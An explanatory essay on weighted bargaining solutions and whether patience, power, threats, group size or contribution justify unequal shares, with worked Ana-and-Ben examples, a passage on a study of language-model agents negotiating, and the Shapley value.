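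Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, outline a different route to the weighted formula, which makes the weight easier to interpret. Suppose the arbitrator ranks all possible outcomes and picks the best one available. Doubling the unit in which we record Ana's utility halves all her numbers, which subtracts a constant from their logarithms. Scale invariance therefore means that only differences between logarithms can matter when the arbitrator compares two outcomes. If her ranking is also continuous, and she always prefers an outcome that is better for both parties, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti implies that she must be adding up these differences with fixed weights. She prefers x to y when

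a·log(x₁/y₁) + (1 − a)·log(x₂/y₂) > 0

The parameter a sets an exchange rate between *percentage* changes in the parties' gains. With weights of 2:1, a 1 per cent increase for Ana makes up for a 2 per cent loss to Ben. At (0.707, 1.0), raising Ana's utility by 1 per cent along the frontier would lower Ben's by 0.02, or 2 per cent, so the arbitrator has no reason to choose a different point.

Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, offer another interpretation of the weights. They require that neither party do worse than its expected payoff from a lottery in which Ana dictates the outcome with probability a and Ben dictates it with probability 1 − a. Only the Nash solution with weight a satisfies both this requirement and independence. They contrast their result with those of Harsanyi and Selten and of Kalai, which characterise the whole family of solutions without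 picking out a particular member.

The axiom picks out a single solution only because someone has already chosen the number it contains. An arbitrator who doesn't know whether Ana's weight should be ½ or 2/3 also doesn't know whether she should get half or two thirds of the lottery tickets.

### One number for every case

The axioms leave the value of a completely open. Kıbrıs interprets the weights as bargaining power, and others have linked them to skill, effort or commitment, but the proof uses none of these interpretations.

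This gives an arbitrator a lot of freedom in any single case. On Ana and Ben's frontier, any division that leaves each of them with some of the good is the weighted Nash solution for some a. If s is Ana's share, the weight that produces it is

a = 2s/(1 + s)

An arbitrator can justify giving Ana 80 per cent of the good by citing a weight of 0.89, or 10 per cent by citing 0.18. Both awards are consistent with every axiom in the theorem. So if an award is efficient and both parties gain, nobody can tell from that award alone that the arbitrator has departed from the axioms, however lopsided it is.

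The restriction matters when she decides a second case. If she used a weight of 0.89 to give Ana 80 per cent of the good, she must give Ana 89 when the partners divide 100 in money. If she splits the money equally instead, she isn't following any weighted Nash solution.

That consistency is strange to want, because the extra weight goes to whoever is listed first, whatever the case is about. Suppose a mediator handles housing disputes, always lists the landlord first, and uses a = 2/3. The landlord then has twice the tenant's weight both in a dispute about unpaid rent and in one about a boiler he failed to repair. The mediator can't tell from the utilities which kind of dispute it is. She could use a separate weight for each kind, but she would need facts from outside the bargaining problem to sort the cases, and the axioms would hold only within each kind.

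Sometimes an arbitrator has a rough idea of the right weight but cannot defend an exact number. Nakada and Nakamura's coarse Nash solutions allow for this by selecting a set of outcomes. In one version, the arbitrator rules out an outcome only if some other outcome is better under every weight she considers reasonable. If she is sure only that a lies between ½ and 2/3, she keeps all the efficient divisions that give Ana between a third and a half of the good. Every coarse Nash solution always includes the outcomes selected by at least one weighted Nash solution.

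This approach satisfies only a weaker form of independence. Nakada and Nakamura justify the weakening with a case in which an arbitrator cannot rank an equal outcome E against an unequal outcome U with a higher total, so she accepts both. Then a new outcome E′ becomes available that everyone prefers to E, but she still can't rank it against U. It seems reasonable to keep U, add E′ and drop E. The usual version of independence for sets forbids this, because it requires E to remain acceptable if U does. An arbitrator who admits she can't compare two outcomes has good reason to reject that requirement.

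### Weighting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

The obvious way to weight the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is to make the parties' fractions of their largest possible gains unequal. If a₁ and a₂ are the most that each party could get, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights, the solution satisfies

(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) : (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) = w₁ : w₂

With weights of 2:1, Ana's fraction should be twice Ben's. On the example's frontier her largest gain is 1 and his is 2, so u₁ = u₂ and the outcome is (0.781, 0.781). Ana gets 61 per cent of the good. The egalitarian solution selects the same outcome without weights, because doubling Ana's fraction happens to offset Ben's largest gain being twice hers.

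Dropping symmetry from Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms isn't enough to get this formula. For example, a rule that always makes Ben's fraction the square of Ana's is efficient, scale invariant and monotonic in their sense, but it has no fixed weights. When the partners divide 100, it gives Ana 62 and Ben 38. When both can get close to their maximum, it gives them almost equal fractions.

Dubra (2001), in *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, rules out such cases with a restricted version of independence. If the parties' largest possible gains shrink in the same proportion and the original solution is still available, it must remain the solution. Suppose a regulation caps both partners' pay at 80. Their largest gains both fall from 100 to 80, and the old division of 62 and 38 is still possible, so Dubra's axiom requires them to keep it. The squaring rule violates the axiom because it moves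 to 58 and 42. A rule with fixed weights of 2:1 satisfies it here, giving 66.7 and 33.3 both before and after the cap.

This version of independence avoids Luce and Raiffa's objection that lost options can hurt one party more than the other. If the regulation caps only Ben's pay, the parties' largest possible gains do not shrink in proportion, so Dubra's axiom does not apply. Driesen (2012) reports in *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution* that Dubra argues a proportional reduction does not change the parties' relative bargaining power. An arbitrator who uses weights for other reasons can accept the axiom without this argument, because the axiom requires only that neither side's largest possible gain has shrunk relative to the other's.

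Weights can also create waste. Suppose Ana and Ben divide 100, but a rule caps Ana's share at 40, while Ben could get the full 100. At weights of 2:1, Ana gets 40/40 of her maximum and Ben gets 50/100 of his. If they stop there, 10 is left undivided. Dubra's solution gives that 10 to Ben, who ends up with 60, so the fractions are 1 and 0.6 and their ratio is no longer 2:1.

Driesen extends this procedure to any number of parties. Everyone's fraction rises in proportion to their weight until some parties can't gain any more. Those parties keep what they have while the others continue to rise in the same proportions, and this repeats until nobody can gain. To characterise this family, Driesen applies Dubra's axiom to *groups*. If options disappear in a way that shrinks the largest gains of a group's members in proportion, and everyone outside the group still gets the same payoff, the whole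 outcome should stay the same. In larger negotiations, the stated weights therefore set the proportions in which the parties' fractions first rise, and the final payoffs can differ considerably from those proportions.

### Proportional solutions

The egalitarian solution has the simplest weighted version. Kalai defined the proportional solutions in his other 1977 paper. They fix the ratio of the gains themselves:

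(u₁ − d₁) : (u₂ − d₂) = w₁ : w₂

With weights of 2:1 the example's outcome is (0.883, 0.441), which gives Ana 78 per cent of the good.

Like the egalitarian solution, these solutions are not scale invariant, so what their weights mean depends on the units of utility. If we double Ben's unit, weights of 2:1 give Ana only 61 per cent of the good, which is what weights of 1:1 would have given her in the old units. Since changing the unit has the same effect as changing the weights, we can't tell from the numbers alone whether an arbitrator who uses 2:1 is favouring Ana or only correcting for the way somebody measured her utility.

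Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes bargaining solutions by whether the size of a utility number has meaning. It has none in the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, but in the egalitarian solution it can represent, for example, the amount a person would be willing to pay. This is why a change of units can always undo the weights in a proportional solution but never in a weighted Nash solution.

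In return, a proportional solution guarantees that no party loses when new options appear, whatever the weights. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends these solutions to games in which smaller groups can also cooperate among themselves. It shows that, given some other weak axioms, the extended solutions are the only ones with this kind of monotonicity. An arbitrator who insists on it therefore has to compare utilities between persons, even if she gives the parties unequal weights.

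Kalai also showed that the proportional solutions give the same result whether people negotiate in stages or all at once. He called the relevant axiom "step-by-step negotiations", as Thomson notes in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*. Suppose only half of the good is available today, and Ana and Ben will divide the other half tomorrow, with today's agreement as the new disagreement point. Under the proportional solution with weights of 2:1, Ana still ends up with 78 per cent of the good. Under the weighted Nash solution with the same weights, her share depends on the schedule. Today each of them gets a quarter of the good, which gives them utilities of (0.5, 0.5). Tomorrow they reach (0.75, 0.875), where Ana has 56 per cent of the good, compared with 50 per cent if they had divided it all at once. Ana would therefore want to negotiate in two stages, and Ben would not.

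Proportional solutions can be very wasteful, though. When Ana can receive at most 40 of the 100, weights of 2:1 give her 40 and Ben 20, and the remaining 40 goes to nobody. This still satisfies Nash's form of efficiency, because Ana can't do any better. Equal weights would give them 40 each and waste only 20, so doubling Ana's weight takes 20 from Ben without giving her any more.

The weights can vary from problem to problem. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a proportional rule whose weights are the parties' largest possible gains. Saglam studies a broader class in which the weights depend on how unequal the possible payoffs are. But these weights all come from the feasible set, so they cannot reflect who worked longer or who was promised what.

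### Weighting the relative utilitarian solution

Peitler gives the first characterisation of the weighted relative utilitarian solution, which maximises

w₁·(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) + w₂·(u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂)

On the example's frontier, weights of 2:1 mean maximising 2u₁ + u₂/2. The maximum is at (1, 0), so Ana gets the whole good, compared with a quarter under equal weights.

Even a tiny difference in weights can leave one party with nothing. If Ana's weight is 0.51 and Ben's is 0.49 when they divide 100 in money, moving a unit from Ben to Ana always raises the weighted sum, so Ana ends up with all 100. Under the weighted Nash solution, Ben's positive weight would guarantee him some gain.

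This follows from how Peitler thinks an arbitrator should deal with risk. His axioms require her to rank outcomes as a rational individual would, so she can never strictly prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to both of those outcomes. He defends this with a case in which two people want the same indivisible item. The only randomising device destroys the item with probability c, and otherwise gives each person an equal chance of getting it. Under the symmetric Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the arbitrator would use the device even if c were 99 per cent, while under the relative utilitarian solution she would not accept any risk of destroying the item. This is a serious objection to the first two solutions. But an arbitrator who sees no value in compromise itself has no reason to choose an intermediate outcome once one party's weight is even slightly larger.

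As with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Peitler found that deleting symmetry was not enough. Two kinds of unwanted rule satisfy all his other axioms.

The first uses equal weights but breaks every tie in Ana's favour. Suppose an arbitrator can give a dollar to Ana, give it to Ben, or invest it in a technology that pays Ben a dollar for certain and pays Ana a dollar with probability λ. If λ is zero, the technology is no better than giving Ben the dollar, and the rule gives the dollar to Ana. If λ is even slightly above zero, the technology has the highest total and the rule selects it. So no value of λ makes the arbitrator indifferent between the technology and giving Ana the dollar. Peitler adds a continuity axiom requiring such a value to exist.

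The second kind of rule changes its exchange rate between Ana and Ben as the available outcomes get better. Peitler excludes it by adding an axiom modelled on the independence condition in the theory of individual choice. The axiom requires two tied outcomes to stay tied when the arbitrator mixes each with the same chance of everyone getting their maximum. With both additions, only the weighted sums remain.

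The continuity axiom also provides a way to find the weights. Start with an arbitrator who would give an indivisible item to Ana. Now improve the alternative, in which Ben gets the item, by adding a probability λ that Ana gets her best outcome as well. The value of λ at which the arbitrator becomes indifferent reveals the ratio of the weights, because

w₂/w₁ = 1 − λ

If she is indifferent at λ = ½, Ana's weight is twice Ben's. Peitler's proof finds the weights in the same way, so this choice determines them just as the triangle determines the weights in the weighted Nash solutions.

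### The same weights in four solutions

All four solutions now have a pair of weights, but the weights serve different functions. The table shows the results on the frontier u₂ = 2(1 − u₁²), where Ana and Ben divide one unit of the good.

| Solution | What the weights do | Outcome at 2:1 | Ana's share at 1:1 | Ana's share at 2:1 | Weights that give Ana half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | set the exponents on the gains | (0.707, 1.0) | 33% | 50% | 2:1 |
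| Kalai-Smorodinsky | set the ratio of the fractions of the largest gains | (0.781, 0.781) | 38% | 61% | 1.41:1 |
| Proportional | set the ratio of the gains | (0.883, 0.441) | 61% | 78% | 0.71:1 |
| Relative utilitarian | multiply the fractions before adding them | (1, 0) | 25% | 100% | 1.41:1 |

Testing the weights on a simple case first can hide these differences. When Ana and Ben divide 100 in money with weights of 2:1, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and proportional solutions all give Ana 66.7 and Ben 33.3, while the relative utilitarian solution gives Ana everything. Someone who chose 2:1 because two thirds of the money seemed right for Ana could not tell from this case which of the first three solutions they had in mind. When the good is divided instead, Ana's share ranges from 50 to 78 per cent depending on which of the three is used.

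Anbarci and Sun's lottery helps explain the pattern. With weights of 2:1, Ana dictates the outcome with probability 2/3 and Ben with probability 1/3. Ana's best outcome is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 2), so the expected payoffs are (0.667, 0.667). Compared with the lottery, the Nash solution raises Ana's payoff by 6 per cent and Ben's by 50 per cent, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises both by 17 per cent. When the partners divide money, neither can do better than the lottery without the other doing worse, so the two solutions coincide. The other two solutions leave Ben worse off than the lottery would, with 0.441 under the proportional solution and nothing under the relative utilitarian one.

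The last column of the table shows that it can be hard to say whom a settlement favours, because the answer depends on which solution is used. If a mediator proposes that Ana and Ben each take half of the good, the proposal implies a larger weight for Ana under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions, but a larger weight for Ben under the proportional solution.

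## Should bargaining power or group size count?

An arbitrator who wants to give Ana twice Ben's weight needs a reason for the number two, and Nash's axioms don't supply one. Economists usually appeal to bargaining power, but that alone explains little, because the usual evidence that someone has bargaining power is that they got a good deal. The turn-taking model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, in which equally impatient bargainers split the money evenly, is more useful here. Its split depends on how much each party loses by waiting, which we can measure separately.

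### Weights from patience

Ana and Ben are again dividing 100 in money. Ana proposes a split, and Ben accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he makes his own proposal after a delay, and they keep taking turns with no deadline. A sum that arrives one round later is worth a fraction δ₁ of the same sum now to Ana, and a fraction δ₂ to Ben. The more patient a person is, the closer their fraction is to 1.

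Let x be the share that Ana keeps when she proposes, and y the share that Ben keeps when he does. Ben accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much to him as waiting a round and keeping y. Ana has no reason to offer him more than that, and Ben reasons the same way about her:

1 − x = δ₂y

1 − y = δ₁x

Solving these equations gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

The argument so far shows only that one consistent pair of plans exists. Rubinstein proved that no other outcome is possible if each party ignores threats the other would not want to carry out. Binmore and colleagues give a shorter proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, which goes as follows when the parties care only about money and delay.

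1. Let m be the smallest share that Ana could end up with in any equilibrium when she proposes first. Let M be the largest share that Ben could end up with when he proposes first.
2. Ben can't hope for more than M next round, so he accepts anything above δ₂M now. Ana can therefore secure 1 − δ₂M, which means that m ≥ 1 − δ₂M.
3. If Ana refuses an offer, she can count on at least m next round. Ben must therefore leave her at least δ₁m, so M ≤ 1 − δ₁m.
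4. Together these give m ≥ 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁m), which rearranges to m ≥ x.
5. The same steps with "smallest" and "largest" swapped show that Ana can't get more than x either. So she gets exactly x, and Ben accepts her first offer.

Whoever proposes first has an advantage, but it disappears as the time between offers shrinks. Suppose Ana's discount rate is r₁ a year, Ben's is r₂, and a round lasts τ years. For small τ, 1 − δ₂ is close to r₂τ and 1 − δ₁δ₂ is close to (r₁ + r₂)τ. The τ cancels, and Ana's share tends to

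r₂/(r₁ + r₂)

Ana has a discount rate of 5 per cent a year and Ben has one of 10 per cent. If they make one offer a year, Ana gets 68 per cent of the total when she starts and 65 per cent when Ben does. If they can answer each other within minutes, she gets two thirds whoever starts. The weighted Nash solution also gives her two thirds when her weight is twice Ben's. Binmore and colleagues show that the match also holds on curved frontiers, with each person's weight equal to 1 divided by their discount rate.

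The result depends on how the parties lose from delay. If each loses a fixed amount per round instead of a percentage, the party who loses less gets almost everything, even when the difference is small. For example, if Ana loses 1 per round and Ben loses 2, she gets all 100 when she proposes first and 99 when he does. The derivation also needs exactly two parties. Shaked found that when three people take turns proposing and all must agree, any division can be an equilibrium if each person values next round's money at half or more of today's.

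Bargainers may settle because they dislike waiting or because they fear that the talks will collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares models of the two motives. Both models approach a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, but the utilities have to reflect whatever creates that pressure. When it comes from a risk of collapse, both parties face the same risk after each refusal, so their weights are equal. Their attitudes to risk then affect the split, as they did when a risk-averse Ana got only a third of the good.

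The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues combines the two pressures. If talks collapse at a rate of λ a year, party i's weight is

1/(λ + rᵢ)

Ana's patience gives her less of an advantage when the venture is more likely to collapse while she waits. If a collapse would leave both partners with nothing, she gets 66.7 when there is no risk of collapse, 60 when λ is 5 per cent and 52.6 when it is 40 per cent.

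### Does patience deserve a larger share?

Rubinstein's model treats Ana and Ben alike, because if they swapped discount rates they would swap shares. Binmore and colleagues point out that we can choose utilities for which the *symmetric* Nash solution gives the same answer. If Ana's utility is the square of her share, x, and Ben's is his share, 1 − x, then the product x²(1 − x) is largest at x = 2/3. The weight of two therefore reflects the partners' different preferences about delay, and using it is not favouritism towards Ana.

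But the fact that Ana would win is not enough reason for an arbitrator to award her more. Suppose Ben's rate is 10 per cent because he is in debt, and Ana's is 5 per cent because she has savings. The formula then gives Ben a third of the money because he is poorer. An award also ends the waiting, so neither of them will suffer the delay that gave Ana her advantage. If their difference in patience matters to a fair settlement, it is because it lets them make a trade. Ben could take his money today and Ana could take hers later with interest, which would suit them both.

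Patience is an even weaker ground when AI agents negotiate, because users can choose how patient their agents are. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. One agent was a buyer who knew whether demand for a product was high or low, and the other was a seller who didn't. They alternated offers on a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds. In most of the experiments, both agents' prompts included both discount factors, the δ₁ and δ₂ of Rubinstein's model.

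The main experiment had 2,160 negotiations, in which each of nine models bargained against a copy of itself under four pairs of discount factors. Stated patience affected the buyer's share more than the model's capability, the buyer's information or who made the first offer did. Together, these four factors explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in shares, and stated patience accounted for 90 per cent of that.

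Still, the buyer's average share changed a lot with the discount factors. The buyer got 40.2 per cent of the surplus with a discount factor of 0.4 against the seller's 0.9, and 70.9 per cent when the two numbers were reversed. The theoretical benchmark for fully rational bargainers was about 13 per cent in the first case and 91 per cent in the second, so the models responded in the expected direction but stayed much closer to an even split. Liang and Xu used models up to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and expect the exact shares to change as companies update their systems.

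Liang and Xu also tested what happens when the prompt misstates the user's patience. They varied one agent's stated discount factor, kept the other agent's at 0.9, and calculated the user's earnings under the true factor. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers, on average, if the prompt overstated it as 0.9. When the true factor was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers if the prompt stated it accurately, but five did better as buyers if the prompt understated it. In Rubinstein's model, by contrast, a more patient player always gets a larger share.

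A person in debt at 10 per cent loses money by waiting, but two AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, and their discount rates are whatever their users typed. If a mediator used Rubinstein's formula to turn these rates into weights, Ana could raise her share from a half to two thirds by entering a rate half as large as Ben's.

### Settlements that power can overturn

A better argument for considering power is that a party may reject or break an agreement that ignores it. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, Powell (1996) added the option of forcing a settlement, for example by going to court or to war, to Rubinstein's model. If they use force, one party wins everything with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Force costs each party something, and each knows only its own cost.

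Powell found that talks never break down if the expected result of using force is the same division that ordinary bargaining would produce. If both sides are neutral about risk, the chance of a breakdown stays the same or rises as the gap between those two divisions grows. Political scientists had long disagreed about whether war is least likely between equals or between a strong state and a weak one. In Powell's model, it is least likely when the existing division of territory is close to what the states would expect from fighting.

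Suppose Ana has an 80 per cent chance of winning the whole 100 in court, and a trial would cost each partner 10. She expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a trial, and Ben expects 20 − 10 = 10. If a mediator proposes 50 each, Ana will refuse. Any split that gives Ana between 70 and 90 is at least as good as a trial for both of them.

This gives each party a floor, and the symmetric Nash solution already keeps both parties at or above their floors, as it did when Ana could earn 20 alone. With the disagreement point at (70, 10), Ana gets 80 and Ben gets 20. A mediator who is unsure what a trial would cost Ana has a reason to propose a share well above her floor. At 80, Ana would have no reason to refuse even if a trial cost her nothing. Uncertainty about the floors can therefore justify favouring the party with the better alternative, but only to reduce the risk of refusal.

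Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, let power decide the whole division. In their example, two siblings split an inheritance of ten euros. A legal dispute would waste seven euros, leaving two for the sibling with the more influential lawyer and one for the other. The Nash solution gives each sibling half of the seven euros they save by agreeing, so they get 5.5 and 4.5 euros.

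Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings would narrow the dispute in stages. They first agree to guarantee each other the two euros and one euro they would get from a fight. A fight over the remaining seven would waste four and again leave two and one, so they raise their guarantees to four and two. Repeating this step brings them to 6.67 and 3.33, the same 2:1 ratio as in the fight. This is also a weighted Nash solution, with weights proportional to what each sibling would get from a fight.

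This is plausible as a prediction if the siblings can keep their partial agreements and still fight over the rest, but it is a much weaker defence of the 2:1 split. Both siblings prefer any division that gives the stronger one between two and nine euros to a fight over the whole inheritance, so five each would avoid that fight just as well. Esteban and Sákovics also mention that the figures could arise from a court dividing the money 7:3, with the better lawyer costing five euros and the worse one two. The ratio then depends on lawyers' fees as well as on the ruling, and an arbitrator would struggle to explain to the weaker sibling why those fees should help decide the inheritance.

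### Threats

Following power is harder to defend when that power is the ability to do harm. Suppose Ana can commit herself to wrecking Ben's equipment if they don't reach an agreement. Ben would then lose 40 and Ana 10, so the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−10, −40). Agreement is now worth 150 more in total than disagreement, and the Nash solution gives each partner 75 of that gain. Ana ends up with 65 and Ben with 35, so she gets 15 more than she would have without the threat, even though she never carries it out.

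In general, when two people divide 100 this way, Ana gets

50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

so she gains from any threat that would hurt Ben more than it hurts her. Nash built this into his 1953 theory, in which both parties choose threats before they bargain. Binmore and colleagues stress that his conclusions hold only if the parties are truly bound to carry the threats out.

The weights in this example are equal throughout, so keeping the symmetry axiom doesn't protect Ben from Ana's threat. An arbitrator can protect him by refusing to count harms that Ana has no right to inflict, which moves the disagreement point back to (0, 0) and the award back to 50 each.

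In *Justice as Fairness*, the philosopher John Rawls (1958) objected to R. B. Braithwaite's theory of fairness, which takes threats into account. Braithwaite had used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians, Matthew and Luke. Matthew plays the trumpet and would rather they both played at once than have silence. Luke plays the piano and would rather have silence. Matthew would therefore lose less than Luke by carrying out a threat to play over the other, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. If their preferences between silence and both playing at once were reversed, Luke would have the advantage.

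Rawls then changes the example so that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether anyone else is playing, and Luke plays violin sonatas. By the same method, it would be fair for Matthew to play whenever he likes. Rawls concludes: "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." He does not object to game theory as an account of how amoral egoists would behave.

He instead asks which principles people would accept if they had to commit to them before knowing the circumstances in which they would apply. Matthew might like to be rewarded for his threat today, but he would be less willing to accept a rule that also rewards whoever can threaten him next year.

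This argument has a gap, because Rawls assumes that the people choosing the principles are roughly equal in power. Someone who expects always to be the stronger party has less to fear from a rule that rewards threats. A tradition of social-contract theory from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier treats morality as a bargain for mutual advantage, and on that view the terms may have to reflect power, or the strong will have no reason to keep them. But Ana's threat, like the sign on the blackboard, explains why Ben might give in without justifying the award. Rawls adds that when one person has to accept what the other would admit is unjust, and both know it, this damages their relationship. That makes rewarding threats a practical problem for partners who have to keep working together.

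### Two people against one

A difference in numbers offers a more respectable reason for unequal weights. Suppose three flatmates share a living room for 90 evenings. Two of them want music and the third wants quiet. If there is music on m evenings, each music lover gains m and the third flatmate gains 90 − m. The symmetric Nash solution for three people maximises

m × m × (90 − m)

The product is largest at m = 60. If we treat the music lovers as one side with a weight of 2/3, we maximise m^(2/3) × (90 − m)^(1/3) and again get 60.

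Kalai proved this result about copies of Ana, and it covers every weighted Nash solution. A weight of 0.6 corresponds to three people on one side and two on the other. If a weight isn't a ratio of whole numbers, larger groups can approximate it as closely as we like. An arbitrator who uses weights of 2:1 may therefore still be applying symmetry, but to people instead of sides.

But the theorem depends on the Nash solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would both give 45 evenings of music, even if ten people wanted music, because that gives every flatmate the same gain. The relative utilitarian solution would give music on all 90 evenings as soon as there were two music lovers against one. So when people share the same outcome, two arbitrators can both treat everyone symmetrically and still disagree about whether group size counts.

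Money is simpler, because each person can have a separate amount. If three people who value money equally must agree how to divide 90, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give them 30 each, so any two of them together get 60.

Suppose two of the three appoint a joint negotiator. If the arbitrator applies the Nash solution to the two remaining bargainers, each side gets 45. The pair loses 15 by joining forces, and its members get 22.5 each. Harsanyi noticed this effect, which economists call the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees.

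The pair loses because two people who could each make proposals and refuse offers now bargain as one. Vidal-Puga's *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions* changes the procedure so that members of a coalition keep their own chances to make proposals. The paradox then disappears in the example it examines.

People often gain by forming unions and buying groups, usually when the other side could otherwise make a deal with only some of them. Suppose a seller has one item that is worth 90 to each of two buyers. If the buyers compete, the price rises to 90, since at any lower price the buyer who missed out would offer more. If they negotiate as one, they can expect to pay about 45. A merger can also help when the members bargain in separate markets. Chae and Heidhues show in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* that two cable companies in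 different areas may get more from broadcasters by combining.

Size alone is a poor guide to bargaining power. Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining* models treaty ratification and finds that a group's total share rises with the majority it requires to approve a deal, and doesn't depend on how many members it has. In this model, a union that needs 80 per cent of its members to vote yes would get a larger total share than one that needs 55 per cent, even if the second union had twice as many members.

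### When to count heads

Axioms about groups don't settle how much numbers should matter either. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of solutions in which the bargaining power of a group with c members is proportional to

c^α

where α is some constant that is zero or more. If nine people face one person, α = 0 treats the two sides equally and gives the nine half of the total bargaining power. With α = ½ they have three quarters, and with α = 1, which counts heads, they have nine tenths. The axioms permit all of these, so the arbitrator has to choose between them on other grounds.

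An arbitrator can choose by asking whether the award would change if the same people organised themselves differently. Suppose three siblings with equal claims jointly inherit 90. If they come separately, each gets 30. If two of them hire the same lawyer and the arbitrator divides the money equally between the two sides, the third sibling's share rises to 45. Sharing a lawyer doesn't change anyone's claim, so the arbitrator should count people rather than sides here. She can do this without weights by listing all three siblings as parties and applying a symmetric solution.

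The same test can favour counting sides. Suppose twelve tenants each negotiate a lease with one landlord, and every lease creates a surplus of 100. If they negotiate separately and split each surplus equally, the landlord gets 600 in total and each tenant gets 50. If the tenants then form an association and a mediator divides the total equally among all thirteen people, each gets about 92, and the landlord loses more than 500 only because the tenants formed an association. If the mediator counts two sides instead, the landlord still gets 600 and each tenant still gets 50. This case differs from the siblings' because the landlord is a party to twelve separate deals, whereas the siblings own a single inheritance in common.

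The arbitrator also has to limit the count to people who will benefit from the settlement. If Ben is a firm with five hundred employees and the settlement goes to its owner, counting the employees would multiply the owner's share for no reason. The employees should count only if the settlement will reach them, for example as wages. If membership is easy to claim, a party may invent members to increase its weight, so the arbitrator needs some way to check who the members are.

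## Should a larger contribution earn a larger share?

A head count gives every member of a side equal weight, including those who did almost none of the work. The others may object that whoever contributed more should get more. This could mean several things, each of which changes a different part of the arbitrator's calculation.

Suppose Ana and Ben can earn 100 together, while Ana could earn 30 alone and Ben could earn 10. Those solo earnings belong in the disagreement point, as Ana's did in an earlier example.

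In a venture with three or more partners, Ana may instead point out that every group earns more with her than without her. The bargaining problem doesn't include this information, so the arbitrator also needs a list of what every possible group could earn.

Or Ana may say that she has already spent 30 on equipment. That money is gone whether or not they agree, so it doesn't change what she gains from an agreement. The Nash solution still gives each partner 50. An arbitrator who thinks Ana should get her money back has to refund the 30 first and divide the remaining 70 equally, which gives Ana 65 and Ben 35. Hours already worked likewise count only if the arbitrator's rule or weights reflect them.

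### Equal and proportional sharing

Let eᵢ be what party i could earn alone, s the surplus from cooperating, and n the number of parties. Under equal sharing, party i gets

eᵢ + s/n

Under proportional sharing, party i gets

eᵢ + s × eᵢ/(e₁ + … + eₙ)

Ana and Ben have a surplus of 60. Equal sharing gives them 60 and 40, and proportional sharing gives them 75 and 25.

The economist Hervé Moulin characterised both rules in 1987 with the same four axioms.

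- *Separability*: how a group's members divide their combined payoff depends only on the size of that payoff and on what each of them could earn alone.
- *No advantageous reallocation*: a group can't raise its combined payoff by shifting stand-alone earnings among its members.
- *Additivity*: each party's part of the surplus grows in a straight line as the surplus grows.
- *Path independence*: the parties end up with the same amounts if they divide part of the surplus now, add it to their stand-alone earnings, and divide the rest later.

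Any three of these axioms rule out everything except equal and proportional sharing. An arbitrator who finds both too extreme might divide half of the surplus equally and half in proportion, which would give Ana 67.5. But if 20 of the surplus arrives first and the other 40 later, the same compromise, applied to each part in turn, gives her 66.7. Any two of the axioms allow a family of compromises, so the arbitrator can choose one by giving up two of the four.

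The axioms don't settle which of the two rules is fairer, and I think the answer depends on what the stand-alone earnings represent. Suppose Ana puts 30 into a fund, Ben puts in 10, and the fund grows to 100. Each unit of money contributed equally to the growth, so proportional sharing makes sense. Splitting the gain equally would also be easy to exploit here. If Ana registered as three investors with 10 each, all four investors would get 25, and she would take 75 instead of 60.

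If the 30 and 10 are salaries the partners could earn elsewhere, proportional sharing is much harder to defend. Ana's salary already counts once, because she gets her 30 before they divide the surplus. Proportional sharing counts it again as a measure of her contribution, although the surplus disappears if either partner leaves. The result is absurd if Ben could earn nothing alone, because he would then get nothing from the venture either, even if it could not exist without him.

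### The Shapley value

With more than two parties, the arbitrator can look at how much each one adds to what the others can earn. Suppose A holds an AI model, and B and C each hold data that would improve it. A can earn 60 with either of them, all three can earn 90 together, and every other group earns nothing. The symmetric Nash solution gives each of them 30, as in the earlier division of 90 among three people. This ignores that B and C can earn nothing without A, while A can still earn 60 with only one of them.

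The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that takes contributions into account. If the parties join one at a time and each receives whatever its arrival adds, a party's Shapley value is the average amount it receives over all the possible orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
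| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 20 | 20 |

In symbols, let v(S) be what group S can earn and |S| its number of members. Party i gets the sum, over every group S that doesn't include i, of

[|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

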